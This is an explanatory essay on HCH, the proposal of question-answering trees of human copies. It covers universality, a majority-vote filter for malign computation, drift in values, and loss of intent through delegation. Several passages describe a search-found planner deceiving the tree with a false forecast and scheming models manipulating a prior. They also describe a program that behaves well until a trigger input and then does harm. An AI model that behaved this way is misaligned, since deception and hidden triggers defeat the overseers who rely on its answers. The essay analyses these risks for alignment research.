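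The remaining disagreement is fairly narrow and concerns whether copies can reach difficult results by steps that somebody understands. Yudkowsky doubts that they can. He chose the neural-network technique in his test case because no everyday metaphor could replace a real understanding of it. He thinks the copies might act as a clever version of a genetic algorithm, a search that varies its candidates and keeps the best. If that search maximised the copies' approval, he would expect it to find ways of hacking them. Christiano called this a disagreement about how far thinking can be divided, and hoped to settle it by finding small, concrete tasks on which their intuitions differed and then running them.

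The example is a stronger objection to low-bandwidth trees than to others. A copy of H who already knows calculus and has a good library is much better placed than one who starts the day knowing only arithmetic, and Yudkowsky himself allowed that a civilisation of long-lived Christianos could do nice things.

The danger also depends on where the instructions came from. A computer's circuits can sort a list correctly even though only the programmer understands sorting. Similarly, if one copy designs a program and understands what it is for, other copies can run it blindly without much danger. Problems arise when no copy ever understood the whole program, either because a search produced it or because thousands of copies each improved a small piece of it.

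### Knowing whatever the program knows

Christiano's main defence, described in 2019, is that a good enough tree would not be deceived by anything running inside it. He calls this property universality. A tree is universal for a class of programs if we would still trust its answers no matter what we learned about those programs' beliefs.

We find out what the tree believes by asking it. A program may lie, so Christiano instead counts any belief that a reasonable observer could read into its code and memory. The observer's interpretation must not supply knowledge that the program lacks. For example, a program that answers "yes" to every question doesn't believe Fermat's Last Theorem just because it says "yes" when asked about it.

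Write 𝔼 for our own expectations, 𝔼ᵀ for the tree's and 𝔼ᶜ for those of the program. The tree dominates the program if, for every bounded quantity X and every simple fact Φ about the beliefs of both,

𝔼[X | Φ(𝔼ᵀ, 𝔼ᶜ)] = 𝔼[𝔼ᵀ[X] | Φ(𝔼ᵀ, 𝔼ᶜ)].

In words, however much we learn about what the tree and the program believe, our best estimate of X is what we expect the tree's estimate to be. The program's opinion adds nothing the tree hasn't already taken into account. In the hive example, the planner knows that the pesticide is harmful and that saying so would defeat its purpose. A tree that dominated the planner would know both things too, so the false forecast wouldn't mislead it.

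Christiano has some ideas about how a tree might manage this. If a program works because it uses a good theory of the data, the tree can look at the same data and come to trust that theory. Sometimes the tree must also translate the program's information into terms people use. For example, a program that simulates Alice in a room atom by atom contains information about whether she is happy, but only as positions of atoms. The tree would have to test hypotheses linking patterns of atoms to people and moods, and keep those that explain the most.

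A universal tree could guard against the malign prior in two ways. It could inspect each candidate model and reject those with aims, because a universal tree would have access to any information a model uses, including a scheming model's aims. Or it could choose the models' starting weights itself. If its weights were better than those used by the agents trying to manipulate its predictions, those agents would predict less accurately than the tree and soon lose influence.

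#### The filter

Christiano also wanted the tree to check its own work, partly because he worried that messages competing inside a tree of 10¹⁰⁰ people could grow into something with aims. He proposed a filter that takes the transcript of a computation, meaning every question, sub-question and answer in it. A second tree looks for the best argument that something in the transcript is wrong, then asks whether, given that argument, the transcript should count as problematic. It does this three times and goes with the majority. If the majority verdict is that the transcript is problematic, the filter replaces the answer with a symbol meaning "rejected". The trees that do the checking apply the same filter to their own sub-questions.

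If failures are independent, a majority vote of three checks can be more reliable than the computation being checked. Suppose a computation turns malign with probability ε and a check takes k times as much work, so that each check turns malign with probability of about kε. The verdict is corrupted only if at least two of the three checks are bad, which has a probability of about 3(kε)². If ε is one in a million and k is 100, this is three in a hundred million, about 33 times rarer than the original failure. If k is 1,000, it is three in a million, so the verdict is less reliable than the original computation. For this value of ε, the filter is worth having only if a check takes less than about 600 times as much work as the original computation.

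Failures needn't be independent, though, because a particular question might set off the same malign process in both the checkers and the tree they are checking. Christiano hopes that such a process would occupy only a small part of the computation, because it is built on top of well-meaning people, and that a smaller tree, too small to run the process, could spot it. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher who summarised the proposal, found this part hard to follow and asked for a concrete example of how malign optimisation could arise on top of people who read only safe inputs.

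Christiano expects deliberate safeguards to outpace accidental hazards as trees grow. This is less reassuring once a search has found a capable planner, because the planner would also use the extra computing power.

#### What universality could miss

A program can be dangerous even if nothing in its knowledge reveals the danger. For example, a program might behave well until somebody factors a particular enormous number, and then do something terrible. Until then, it may have no plan to deceive anyone, so a tree with all the program's knowledge would find none. Christiano treats this as a separate problem. He would look for inputs that could make the program misbehave, including descriptions such as "the number has been factored", which a checker could use without factoring the number.

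Hubinger raised a related difficulty. A search for ways to deceive people might leave behind only a table of responses. Inspecting the table would reveal no beliefs or intentions, so the tree would have to understand the whole process that produced it. In the hive example, the tree would have to check both the search and the winning program.

Universality is also hard to reconcile with limits on reading. Christiano doesn't expect a tree to be universal if its copies read anything they like. But tightly limited copies lose the kind of knowledge that Dai's translator relies on, so the tree no longer dominates a person who has that knowledge. Christiano suggests judging such a tree from the viewpoint of somebody who also lacks the knowledge. He thinks this is probably all right, though he admits it risks assuming what it is supposed to prove.

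### Copies that inspect each other

The inspections that Udell borrowed from Christiano, in which a partner reads each node's transcript, take less work. A partner should be good at catching the start of a dangerous search. The node that asked for the shortest program fitting the hive data wrote its request down, and a partner who knew about planners could object before anyone ran the search. The partner would be much worse at judging the result, because an hour may not be enough to work out what 5,900 bits of dense code are for. Inspection is almost useless against the second route, because the partner would read that a copy in state 14 wrote a 0 and moved left, check the rule, and find that the copy had followed it correctly.

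A partner could do better by consulting copies of its own, but the number of copies then grows quickly. If every inspection uses a tree as large as the one it inspects, and the same applies at each level below, each level doubles the total. Ten levels of nodes with ten questions each would take about a trillion copies instead of 1.1 billion.

### Banning open-ended search

The simplest remedy is to forbid the searches, as Udell's rulebook does. Hubinger writes that HCH "is just a bunch of humans after all", and that if the designers can tell those humans not to run arbitrary Turing machines, there is a strong case that the tree is aligned.

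Other researchers thought the tree's safety depended mostly on the instruction. One replied that the tree would need a whole set of rules, including one against searching through all possible texts for the one H would approve of most. That search runs no unknown program, but it would find whatever text best exploits H's weaknesses. The same researcher expected that it would take a lot more alignment work to write rules that prevent such searches and still leave the tree capable. Another pointed out that human society is also made up only of humans, and it often does things that no intelligent person would have chosen.

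A low-bandwidth tree may be unable to follow the rule, because it may only be able to do difficult things by running programs that nobody understands. Hubinger answered that this would make the tree uncompetitive rather than unsafe. He also doubted that low-bandwidth trees could do much. But a critic noted that any tree is safe if it answers only arithmetic questions, so claiming that HCH is aligned means little without also claiming some level of ability. Hubinger accepted this. On balance, he thought real people with careful instructions would be more likely to form an uncompetitive tree than an unaligned one.

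#### The Ramanujan problem

*Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?* gives an example of what a tree might lose. The Indian mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan produced nearly 3,900 results, many of them through flashes of insight that he couldn't explain. He once heard a puzzle about a street with houses numbered 1 to n, where n is between 50 and 500. The numbers to the left of one house add up to the same total as the numbers to its right. Ramanujan said he knew at once that the answer was a continued fraction, and he gave one that solved the whole class of problems.

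Copies of H could solve the original puzzle without any insight. The two totals are equal when n(n + 1)/2 = x², so the copies could try all 451 values of n and find that only n = 288 works, with x = 204. This search is harmless because a list of whole numbers cannot contain a planner, and a sensible ban would allow it. The search would not give the copies Ramanujan's general method, in which successive fractions close to the square root of 2 give every solution. One of these fractions is 577/408, where 577 is 2n + 1 and 408 is 2x.

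People have since confirmed nearly all of Ramanujan's results by explicit steps, so a tree could presumably do the same. But according to the essay, explicit steps probably could not reproduce the intuition that found them. A search might find a theorem-proving program that reasoned as Ramanujan did. A tree that banned such searches would miss the program's theorems, while one that allowed them would need to understand the program to trust it, which is what universality requires.

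In the discussion of the essay, one reader suggested that the tree could reverse-engineer the program, but saw no reason to think this would take little computation. It might require new theory about how to reason under uncertainty in mathematics, and the computation needed could grow faster than any fixed multiple, or even any fixed power, of the program's running time. That would be a serious problem for the filter, which isn't worthwhile if k is too large. Another reader proposed a weaker filter that rejects any computation the tree can't understand within its budget. This preserves safety but gives up the claim that the tree knows everything its programs know, so the filter would reject an honest Ramanujan as well as the planners.

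A tree can partly avoid this problem in mathematics, because it can check a proof without trusting whatever found it. The copies could run the search in isolation, have a simple program verify the proof, and read only the verdict, which also protects them from anything frightening in the proof. They would know that the theorem is true but not understand why. They can't check the hive forecast this way, because nobody can compare it with the truth until the farms have sprayed.

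## How a person's judgement holds up under very long or repeated deliberation

Whether to approve a pesticide depends partly on how much the lives of insects should count against the income of farmers, which no proof or field trial can settle. Christiano offered HCH as a way to specify a person's enlightened judgement, so it ought to handle such questions. The hope is that an enormous amount of careful thought would improve on H's first reaction. But nobody has ever thought about anything for a thousand years, and over that time a decent person's judgement might improve, or it might change without getting better.

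### One long life or many short ones

A single copy of H could do that much thinking over years, keeping all its memories. Or many fresh copies could each start from the same rested state, think for an hour or a day, and leave notes for the others. HCH uses fresh copies, and its questions and answers are the notes.

A long-lived copy can become an expert. After ten years of studying insect nervous systems, it has a feel for the subject that no summary could give a beginner, and it remembers doubts it never wrote down. But it may also become exhausted or lonely, come to care about different things, or lose its mind. Its old friends might not be able to tell whether it had grown wiser, because they would not know the subject well enough to judge its reasons for its new opinions.

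Fresh copies avoid the effects of long deliberation, because the billionth copy is exactly as rested, sane and kind as the first. Only the material they read changes. A copy who reads a note that begins "We have established that insects feel no pain" starts from that claim and doesn't have time to redo the work behind it. Strange conclusions can therefore build up in the notes even though every reader is the same person, much as they do in chains of people who learn from one another.

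Choosing where to buy a house shows why fresh copies might still be a good substitute for a long life. Someone with years to spare could visit every neighbourhood in a hundred cities and compare their safety, prices and parks. Many copies could do it in a day if each checked one feature of one neighbourhood and other copies combined the reports. This works because each check makes sense on its own. It's much less clear that combining reports could produce a change of heart about insects. Some researchers who compare HCH to one person thinking for a very long time add that the comparison need not be exact. They say it would be enough if a large team of non-experts could match an expert.

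### From a simulated philosopher to a tree

HCH descends from a proposal that relied on a long-lived copy of a person. In *A formalization of indirect normativity*, Christiano (2012) tried to make precise what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls indirect normativity, in which designers give an AI a way to find out what its values should be instead of a list of values. Christiano defined a simulated person in an environment with unlimited computing power. The person thinks for as long as necessary and then outputs a number, which the AI tries to control. The AI only has to reason about what the person would conclude. It doesn't have to run the simulation, just as we don't have to run it to be fairly sure that the person would disapprove of torture.

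Christiano presented this as the first precise goal he knew of that was "not terrible", meaning that pursuing it would not obviously lead to terrible consequences. He did not consider it an adequate solution. In the forum discussion *Formalizing Value Extrapolation* (2012), he explained that people facing a possible catastrophe could concentrate on surviving and leave the philosophy to someone with more time.

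One reader asked Christiano to imagine being kidnapped and told to spend the rest of his life in a box, deciding whether to cure a man named Brad of cancer. The right answer is obvious, but after ten years the prisoner might be mentally ill, or might say no out of spite. Christiano replied that someone with unlimited computing power would start by making the box extremely pleasant and filling it with company, such as copies of themselves or simulations of other people.

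The same reader thought this would create new problems. A person who can simulate anything might start by simulating an attractive companion and never get round to the philosophy. Early choices about the surroundings could also affect later ones, so small differences at the start could lead to very different conclusions. Another objection in the thread was that the first person would have to keep their own values steady while organising a community that did the same, and that this was far too hard for one person.

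Christiano pointed out that anyone who discovered an infinitely powerful computer on their desk would realise they were in a hypothetical situation, and might then change their mind about how much hypothetical people matter. Dai added that if the person's values turned out to be largely selfish, they might tell the AI to serve the simulated people instead of the living ones.

HCH still defines an answer by what a person would conclude in an impossible situation, but the person consults copies of themselves instead of deliberating for centuries. Each copy thinks for a few days at most, so none has to stay sane for a century. The copies can still work out that they are hypothetical, and an H who cares about the other copies might be reluctant to start a billion of them on a tedious task.

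### Fully informed advisers

Philosophers had been arguing about similar imaginary people for decades. Our desires are often a poor guide to what is good for us. For example, we may want to drink from a glass without knowing that it contains bleach. One response is that something is good for a person if a fully informed and perfectly rational version of that person would advise them to pursue it. Connie Rosati (1995) called such views Ideal Advisor theories and argued against them. She argued that nobody could take up the fully informed viewpoint, because appreciating some lives requires a character that is incompatible with appreciating others.

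David Sobel's objections (1994) are closer to the details of HCH. As the forum writer crazy88 and a co-author explain them, Sobel starts from the claims that we can judge some lives only by living them, and that living one life can leave us unable to experience another without bias. The most plausible adviser would therefore live each life in turn, forget it before starting the next, and regain all the memories at once after the last.

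Sobel doubts that this would produce good advice. Remembering a monk's life from the viewpoint of someone who has also been a gambler and a general may be nothing like being the monk, so the adviser might misjudge it. So many memories might also drive the adviser insane. We could stipulate that the adviser stays sane, but perhaps anyone enough like us to speak for us would go insane, in which case no suitable adviser exists.

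The copies in an HCH tree resemble this adviser before the memories return. Each starts without the others' experiences, so none has to cope with a thousand lives at once, but the root never gets the memories. If Sobel is right that some lives can only be judged by experiencing them, a report that a monk's life was "satisfying, 8 out of 10" leaves out what the root would need to judge it. The copy who wrote the report also lacked that experience, having only spent an hour reading about the life in a library.

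Another of Sobel's objections is that people's outlooks change over time, so each of us has many idealised versions who may disagree. Exact HCH largely avoids this by copying H at a single moment. That makes the answer definite, but the choice of moment is arbitrary. A tree built from H as of last spring, or from H before the birth of a child, might have given different advice. Sobel also worries that an adviser used to near-perfection would conclude that someone living an ordinary life would be better off dead. This danger is much smaller in HCH, because every copy still has an ordinary life to compare with.

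crazy88 and the co-author suggest replacing the single adviser with a parliament, an idea they take from Bostrom. Simulated versions of the person, who have developed from different starting times along different paths, would vote and trade with one another. No member has to forget anything, and the votes combine the voices. However, no member can compare all the lives, and if most of the paths lead to madness, picking members at random could give a parliament of the mad.

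### Different routes, different values

In 2021 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith asked what would make one process of reflection better than another. He imagines "galaxy Joe", a version of himself with full information and a brain the size of a galaxy. Galaxy Joe's ideal world consists of patterns of light bouncing between tiny machines, and ordinary Joe can't understand why. Galaxy Joe says that choosing a world of happy puppies instead would be a dreadful mistake. Ordinary Joe has to decide whether he is hearing from a wiser self or from something no longer like him in any way that matters.

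The order of a person's experiences can have a lasting effect on their values. Carlsmith describes someone who meets a woman who loves the Stoics and cryptocurrency, moves to Delaware with her, reads Seneca and starts spending time with libertarians. Meeting someone else would have led this person to different values. In another of his examples, a novel that contains no falsehoods reliably turns altruists into egoists. An altruist would call this change brainwashing before reading the novel and an insight afterwards.

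Pólya's urn, a standard model from probability theory, shows how reflection can converge even though chance determines the answer it converges to. Suppose H starts with one reason to give insects moral weight and one reason not to. H meets a new argument every day, and the chance that it strikes H as favouring the insects equals the share of H's existing reasons that already do. That share gradually stops moving, but the value it settles at is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100%. After the first hundred arguments, the final share will typically be within about five percentage points of the current one, so another ten thousand years would change little. An H whose views had been stable for centuries might conclude that they had found the truth, when their views only reflected which arguments happened to come first.

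*Against Utilitarianism* quotes a passage pointing out that, on the usual version of these theories, the idealised response constitutes the fact about value rather than tracking an independent one. So if two runs reach different conclusions about how much insects matter, both are right by definition, unless something makes one process better than the other. If there were an independent fact, we could say that some runs came closer to it than others.

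Carlsmith considers several ways to settle which process of deliberation H should trust, and finds problems with each. Knowing all the facts wouldn't settle how to weigh an intuition against a simple principle. H's present opinions about how to reflect may conflict or be mistaken. Asking which process an idealised H would choose is circular, and the test is too easy to pass, because someone whom a process has turned into a paperclip maximiser will approve of that process. More checking doesn't obviously help either. Carlsmith imagines ten copies who think for a thousand years and take no step that ten others would reject after a thousand years of their own, then asks why it shouldn't be a hundred copies or a billion years.

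Anyone who runs HCH has to choose the depth and the branching factor. If answers to ethical questions changed with each added level, there would be no obvious reason to prefer ten levels to eleven.

Carlsmith thinks most reasonable routes may still end close together, and that even without full agreement they may overlap a lot. He doubts that any plausible version of himself would devote its life to eating bricks or torturing cats. A tree could look for overlap by starting several subtrees with different readings and reporting only what they agreed on. This would be a reasonable precaution for a big decision, but it would leave many of the hardest questions unanswered.

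### Values outside familiar conditions

Dai also doubts that people's values are reliable on unfamiliar inputs. The wiki page *Human safety problem* quotes a comparison of humans to "a really badly designed AI" that has passed tests only on a very narrow range of inputs. Dai expects our values to give more or less random answers far outside that range. He includes cases where a well-meaning AI gives people new powers and choices faster than their moral development can keep up.

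His example is a player deciding whether it would be wrong to switch off a computer game that has accidentally evolved creatures who seem to be sentient. The answer might depend on whether the player saves the game first and plans to resume it, or on whether identical creatures are alive in another copy. Keeping the game running is also risky, because if the creatures don't matter, it wastes resources that could do a lot of good elsewhere. A deep HCH tree could reach questions like this quite quickly, since its own copies are in a similar position to the creatures.

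Another researcher told Dai that gut feelings are the real safeguard. If a grand theory of society implies that we must kill a whole class of people, we should trust our feeling that killing them is wrong over the theory. Dai replied that evolution and experience trained our gut feelings on a narrow set of cases, so they are unreliable outside it. Both points seem right, which is a problem for H, because the same kind of feeling that keeps H from supporting an atrocity might also lead H to wrongly dismiss the creatures in the game.

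*Evolutionary debunking and value alignment* (Dale and Saad, 2024) discusses a type of argument that would come up in any long reflection. Suppose you learn that a pill caused your belief that baobab trees come from Australia. The belief might still be true, but you no longer have a good reason to hold it. According to evolutionary debunking arguments, values similarly lack justification because natural selection shaped them, and it rewards reproduction rather than moral truth. Some versions apply only to particular values, such as self-interest or the wish to punish. The most ambitious version applies to all values and leaves no known way to find better ones.

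A copy that accepted one of these arguments could change its values drastically in an afternoon. The change might be moral progress or a mistake, and we couldn't tell which from its size. Dale and Saad note that these arguments are very controversial, and that it can be reasonable to reject an argument that would overturn most of what we believe. An H who followed that policy would be more stable but slower to accept a sound radical argument.

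### A model of drift

Changes in values don't have to be sudden. Let x be the distance, in some direction, between H's current values and H's original ones. One unit is a change so large that the original H would no longer trust the changed person to make decisions for them. Each day adds a small random change of about 0.01 units, and r is the share of the existing deviation that survives the day:

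x(t+1) = r·x(t) + 0.01·ε(t),

where ε(t) is random, with an average of zero and a standard deviation of one. If r = 1, nothing pulls H back, and the spread (the standard deviation of x) after t days is 0.01√t. If r is below one, the spread settles near 0.01/√(1 − r²). The step size is invented.

| Time spent thinking | Spread with no anchor (r = 1) | Spread when 99% of the deviation survives each day (r = 0.99) |
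|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 1 year | 0.19 | 0.07 |
| 27 years | 1 | 0.07 |
| 1,000 years | 6 | 0.07 |
| 10,000 years | 19 | 0.07 |

If H is pulled back towards a fixed starting point by only 1% of the distance each day, H stays recognisably the same person forever. Without that pull, H is probably unrecognisable within a few centuries. The pull also limits the effect of a consistent bias. If a bias moves H an extra 0.001 units in the same direction every day, H moves about 3,650 units in 10,000 years without the pull, but settles 0.1 units from the starting point with it.

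The same equation describes fresh copies if x is the deviation in the notes and r is the share of it that a new reader accepts. The deviation drifts as far as it would in a long-lived copy if readers trust the notes completely, but its spread stays near 0.012 if they rework half of what they inherit.

A tree can also do the same work as a single sequence of thinkers with fewer handovers in any one line of thought. The ten-level tree does about three million years of work, but if each node sends all its questions at once, no line of thought passes through more than nine handovers down and nine up. At 0.01 per handover, the spread is only about 0.04 even with no anchor. This advantage shrinks if each question depends on the answer to the last one, because a stray idea can then travel from subtree to subtree. Difficult philosophical work probably needs many such steps in sequence.

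An anchor pulls H back from discoveries as well as errors. With r = 0.99, less than 3% of any change remains after a year unless H keeps finding new support for it. A strong anchor might have kept an H born in 1700 kind and honest, but also comfortable with slavery.

### What could hold judgement in place

New observations can keep a person's judgement on factual questions from drifting. For questions about values, the best anchor available is probably the saved state of H that every fresh copy starts from. Starting from that state completely resets moods, habits and loyalties, whereas a long-lived copy has only its memory of what it used to care about. However, the accumulated notes carry over. A tree could regularly give fresh copies an ethical question without the notes and see whether they reach a similar answer to copies that have them. If they don't, H still has to decide whether the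 notes contain an error or an insight.

*Aligning Superintelligent Humans*, an essay on people who might enhance their own minds, suggests other ways to keep a person's values stable. Through introspection, people who understand how their values form may notice when those values are shifting. Working in a group could also keep one person from going in a strange direction because of private quirks or what the essay calls "social starvation". A reader suggested leaving behind an earlier version of the person with the power to undo changes.

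If an earlier version of H reviews the changes in H's judgement, it should be the original. A reviewer who compares H only with the H of the day before sees a change of 0.01 each time and never objects, even as the total passes one unit. The original H would notice the total change but might not understand the reasons for it, and would then have to either block something they don't understand or let it through.

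Colleagues can limit a person's drift, but they help much less if they all drift in the same direction. Suppose a hundred colleagues keep pulling each other back to the group's average view. If their daily changes are independent, the average typically moves a tenth as far each day as one person would, and its spread reaches one unit after about 2,700 years instead of 27. But if the colleagues are copies of H who read the same books and react in the same way, they drift together, and the group hardly limits the drift.

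### Like-minded groups and isolated crews

People who discuss a question only with others who share their leaning tend to become more extreme in that leaning. Social psychologists call this group polarisation. For example, people who mildly oppose a new tax will often oppose it more firmly after discussing it with each other.

Copies of H are more like-minded than any ordinary group, so an H who leaned slightly towards banning a pesticide might become very sure of it after reading the work of ten other copies. But people in like-minded groups become more extreme partly because they hear new arguments for their own side, and a copy of H already knows most of what another copy would say. The effect should be strongest when copies have researched separately, because each may have looked mainly for evidence that fitted the shared leaning. A shift after one discussion doesn't show whether opinions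 would keep moving over a hundred rounds or stop after two. In Ko and Geiping's debates between copies of one language model, the copies did not reliably drive each other to extremes.

Isolation is a danger mainly to long-lived copies. People who spend months in a polar station or a mock spacecraft can develop low mood, sleep poorly and clash with colleagues, though some cope much better than others.

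Members of such crews are usually screened volunteers with company, useful work and a date for going home. If some of them still struggle, choosing H carefully would matter but might not be enough. Ten thousand years is thousands of times as long as these stays, and too far beyond anyone's experience for us to estimate its effects. A simulated person might also avoid some of the causes, such as cramped quarters. Low mood is also different from a change in values, which is the kind of drift that matters most here.

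### Short sessions in a calm setting

Defenders of HCH can answer that its design already avoids most of these dangers. H works for an hour or a day in a quiet office, on a question usually unrelated to the meaning of life, and every session is H's first. In Udell's version, H is also carefully chosen and in a calm research frame of mind. Dai himself thinks idealised humans could be safer than real ones if they lived with other people in a familiar, supportive virtual environment, protected from manipulation and from situations they weren't ready for. Christiano has argued that such people wouldn't have to miss important experiences, because they could choose to have them when they thought it would improve their views.

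This is a convincing answer to fatigue, loneliness and madness. It also works well for questions like the county's mite counts, where a copy needs ordinary competence and the notes are mostly facts that someone could check. It is less convincing for questions about values, because a copy can be calm and still find the question unfamiliar. A well-rested copy deciding whether the creatures in the game matter has the same untested intuitions as a tired one, and only a day to examine them. A sensible person who has one day and reads in the notes that thousands of earlier copies have already settled the matter will probably believe it.

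## Coordination failures and lost purposes among well-meaning copies

Each copy starts fresh, which keeps H rested but leaves the copy knowing almost nothing about why anyone wants its answer. A lost purpose is a subtask that a copy keeps working on after the subtask has stopped serving the question it came from. This can happen without carelessness or deception. Many people who have worked in a large organisation have finished a report that no longer mattered to anyone. An HCH tree has no careers or office politics, but researchers disagree about how much of this waste their absence would prevent.

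### One question, four levels down

Suppose a head teacher asks HCH what to do about classroom ventilation that drowns out the teachers. The question doesn't mention fresh air, because everyone knows what ventilation is for. The table shows one line of sub-questions, from the root to a copy four levels below.

| Level | Question the copy receives | What the person asking took for granted |
|---|---|---|
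| Root | Pupils can't hear the teacher over the ventilation. What should the school do? | The rooms must stay fit to learn in |
| 1 | How could the school make its ventilation quieter without replacing it? | Thirty people have to breathe in each room |
| 2 | What is the cheapest way to make a classroom duct fan 10 decibels quieter? | The fan should move as much air as before |
| 3 | How does the noise of this fan depend on its settings? | Changing the settings is only one of several options |
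| 4 | At what speed is this fan 10 decibels quieter? | Somebody else will decide whether slowing it is acceptable |

The copy at level 4 uses a common engineering rule that changing a fan's speed by a factor r changes its noise by about 50 log₁₀ r decibels. A drop of 10 decibels needs r = 0.63, so the copy answers "about 63% of full speed". Level 3 passes this on. Level 2 compares slowing the fan with buying a £400 silencer (an invented price) and recommends slowing the fan, which is free. Level 1 and the root agree, and the school turns down its fans.

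A fan's airflow is roughly proportional to its speed, so each classroom loses 37% of its fresh air. If a fan used to deliver 250 litres per second to 30 people, each person now gets about 5 litres per second instead of 8. The pupils can hear the teacher again, but the rooms are stuffy by mid-morning.

Every copy did its best with the wording it received and answered its own question correctly. The failure began when H had to put an intention into a sentence for a reader who knew nothing about the case, and left out what seemed too obvious to write. What seems obvious depends on what H has just been reading. The copy at level 3 knew about the fan but not about the room full of children that the root had in mind. The easiest way to satisfy an incomplete description often sacrifices whatever the description omits, because the description gives no reason to preserve it.

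Copies of H have an advantage over strangers here. The copy at level 2 knows how H phrases things and that fans move air. It would probably wonder why H wanted a quieter fan and add a warning about airflow, which the copies above it would then have to pass on. H's good sense might well be enough in a case this familiar, but it helps much less when a copy can't guess the missing purpose, such as a plan to use the classrooms for exams in July.

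A survey of 2,363 people in 215 departments suggests which parts of an instruction survive delegation. Control over results passed through three levels of hierarchy with little loss, but control over how people worked depended on local conditions and hardly carried over between levels. In the school example, the bottom of the tree received "10 decibels" unchanged but not the reason for wanting quiet.

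Suppose the school writes back to complain about the air, and H uses the tree's records to find out what went wrong. An ordinary mistake would be fairly easy to trace. If every copy asked ten questions, a tree with four levels below the root would have 11,111 copies, but H could check the root's ten answers, follow the bad one down, and reach the source in about 40 checks. This method fails here because each answer is right for the question it was given. The fault might also lie in how two good answers fit together, and each set of ten answers has 45 pairs to check. Repeating a question in the same words doesn't help either, since an identical copy will tend to give the same answer.

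Wentworth, who argued that competing messages could take over a tree, expects ordinary human reflexes to make this worse. When a test gives an unexpected result, people tend to blame some other part of the work, and the more convincing of these claims would travel further up the tree.

### How much of an intention survives

The economist Oliver Williamson put this kind of loss into a simple model, which Williamson (1967), in *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size*, used to explain why firms don't grow forever. Let a be the fraction of a superior's intentions that a subordinate carries out, somewhere between zero and one. If a is the same at every level, an organisation with n levels has n − 1 handovers, and the fraction of the top person's intentions that reaches the bottom is

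A = aⁿ⁻¹.

If a is 0.95, ten levels leave 63%, and ten handovers leave 60%. In HCH, answers also have to come back up the tree. If they lose as much as questions do, ten handovers each way leave 36%.

| Fraction kept at each handover | After 4 handovers | After 10 | After 20 | After 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 96% | 90% | 82% | 37% |
| 0.95 | 81% | 60% | 36% | 0.6% |
| 0.80 | 41% | 11% | 1% | Almost nothing |

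Williamson thought the loss would occur even if subordinates fully shared their superiors' objectives, and would be worse if they didn't. *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability* (van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn, 2015) quotes his reasons at length. One is that each new level adds another retelling, which can distort the message. In one of Bartlett's experiments, 18 people redrew a picture of an owl in turn and ended up with a recognisable cat. The other is that the person at the top has limited time, so learning about new parts of the organisation means learning less about the old ones. Both reasons apply to an HCH tree whose root has one hour.

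The limit on a firm's size, however, depends on wages. If each manager supervises s people, the bottom level has sⁿ⁻¹ workers and their useful output is (as)ⁿ⁻¹. With s = 10 and a = 0.95, adding a level multiplies useful output by 9.5. The firm eventually stops growing because it pays every worker a full wage, while the useful fraction of their work shrinks with each added level. Copies in an ideal tree cost nothing, so this limit disappears if the product a × s is greater than one.

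That helps with a task such as searching a million old letters for a name, where the root can discard irrelevant results. It doesn't help with the fans, because the root needed one recommendation that served its purpose and couldn't tell from the answer which part of that purpose had been lost.

The model also assumes that nobody repairs a garbled instruction. The economists Marris and Mueller allowed for monitoring that reduces errors along the way. van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn reject this because, they argue, a copy of a message can't be more faithful than the original. But the reader of a garbled message may know things it left out, and a copy of H knows a great deal about H. A tree with references could also attach the root's question to every subtask, so that each copy compares its work with the original question instead of the latest retelling. Level 4 would then have seen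 that the fan served a classroom.

Reading the original question takes some of every copy's hour, though, and exposes every copy to outside text, which tight limits on messages are supposed to prevent. It also wouldn't help much with many subtasks. Someone who reads "What should the county do about its bees?" before converting a table of temperatures may still not know which temperatures matter.

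*Reducing Control Loss in Organizations* uses Williamson's model to compare other remedies, including a second chain of command, in organisations with 3 to 11 levels. If two chains each preserve 60% of an intention and their losses are random and independent, 84% gets through at least one of them. Two chains of identical copies would gain less, because they would tend to leave out the same obvious things.

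van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn go further than Williamson by letting the quality of communication change over time. In their simulation, every hierarchy eventually becomes uncontrollable, even in a stable environment, because the people at the top no longer have the information they need to find out what is wrong. Exact HCH mostly avoids this slow decline, since each outside question starts a new tree. It could return if trees passed on notes or working rules to later trees.

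### The dispute over shared goals

In 2022, Wentworth made a wider case against dividing problems among copies, which he presented as a deliberately one-sided statement of his intuitions. He compared HCH to an infinite bureaucracy. In his view, most real bureaucrats are decent people trying to help, but their organisations still work badly because coordination is scarce, and so are good interfaces, meaning ways of dividing work that let people do their part without understanding the rest.

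He grants that people divide some problems very well, as in factories and competitive markets. But a tree meant to solve AI alignment would have to divide almost every problem it meets, and a single sub-problem that can't be divided might spoil the result. He also accepts that a hundred people can do more in a month than one person can, but he doubts this holds if nobody is allowed to take on a large piece of the problem.

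Wentworth's example is a business owner who knows what the business needs but knows no law, and who needs a contract from a lawyer who doesn't know the business. He expects that an owner who was also an expert in contracts would produce a much better contract than the two of them together. He used this reasoning to predict the results of "sandwiching", a type of experiment proposed by Ajeya Cotra in which a person without expertise tries to get expert-level work out of a knowledgeable AI model. Another researcher objected that sandwiching tests any method of getting good work from such a model, not just dividing the problem.

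Another participant in the discussion gave an example from engineering. Ten people designing a device had to explain things to each other constantly, because the best fix for a problem with a laser might be to change an algorithm, and a problem with a chip might show that they had misunderstood what the customer needed. Replacing the ten with a hundred people who each spent a tenth of the time would have wrecked the project. The school has a similar problem, because the best remedy for a loud fan might be to move the teacher's desk, and a copy who hears only about fans won't think of it.

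#### Dai's objection

Wei Dai thought Wentworth was too quick to apply lessons from human institutions. People in organisations are expensive and have different interests, whereas the ideal tree has unlimited free labour and its copies of H all have the same interests. Dai had studied economic theories of why firms exist and where markets waste resources, and he believed they all depend on participants wanting different things. He argued that most of the inefficiencies in these models would vanish if everyone wanted the same thing.

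Wentworth drew a different lesson from some of the same literature. He thinks the main difficulty is assigning credit, which means working out whose contribution caused a good or bad result. Economists usually treat this as a matter of incentives, but he thinks the information it provides is at least as important. He had worked at start-ups of about 20 people that had plenty of coordination problems even though the people mostly seemed to want the same thing.

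A third participant supported him with a story about a shared house early in the Covid pandemic. The residents spent hours each week negotiating rules about takeaway food and outdoor walks, then replaced the rules with a charge of one dollar for each one-in-a-million chance of infection that a resident took on. They all trusted each other to report honestly, but the charge still saved a lot of effort because residents could see from it how much their choices cost the others.

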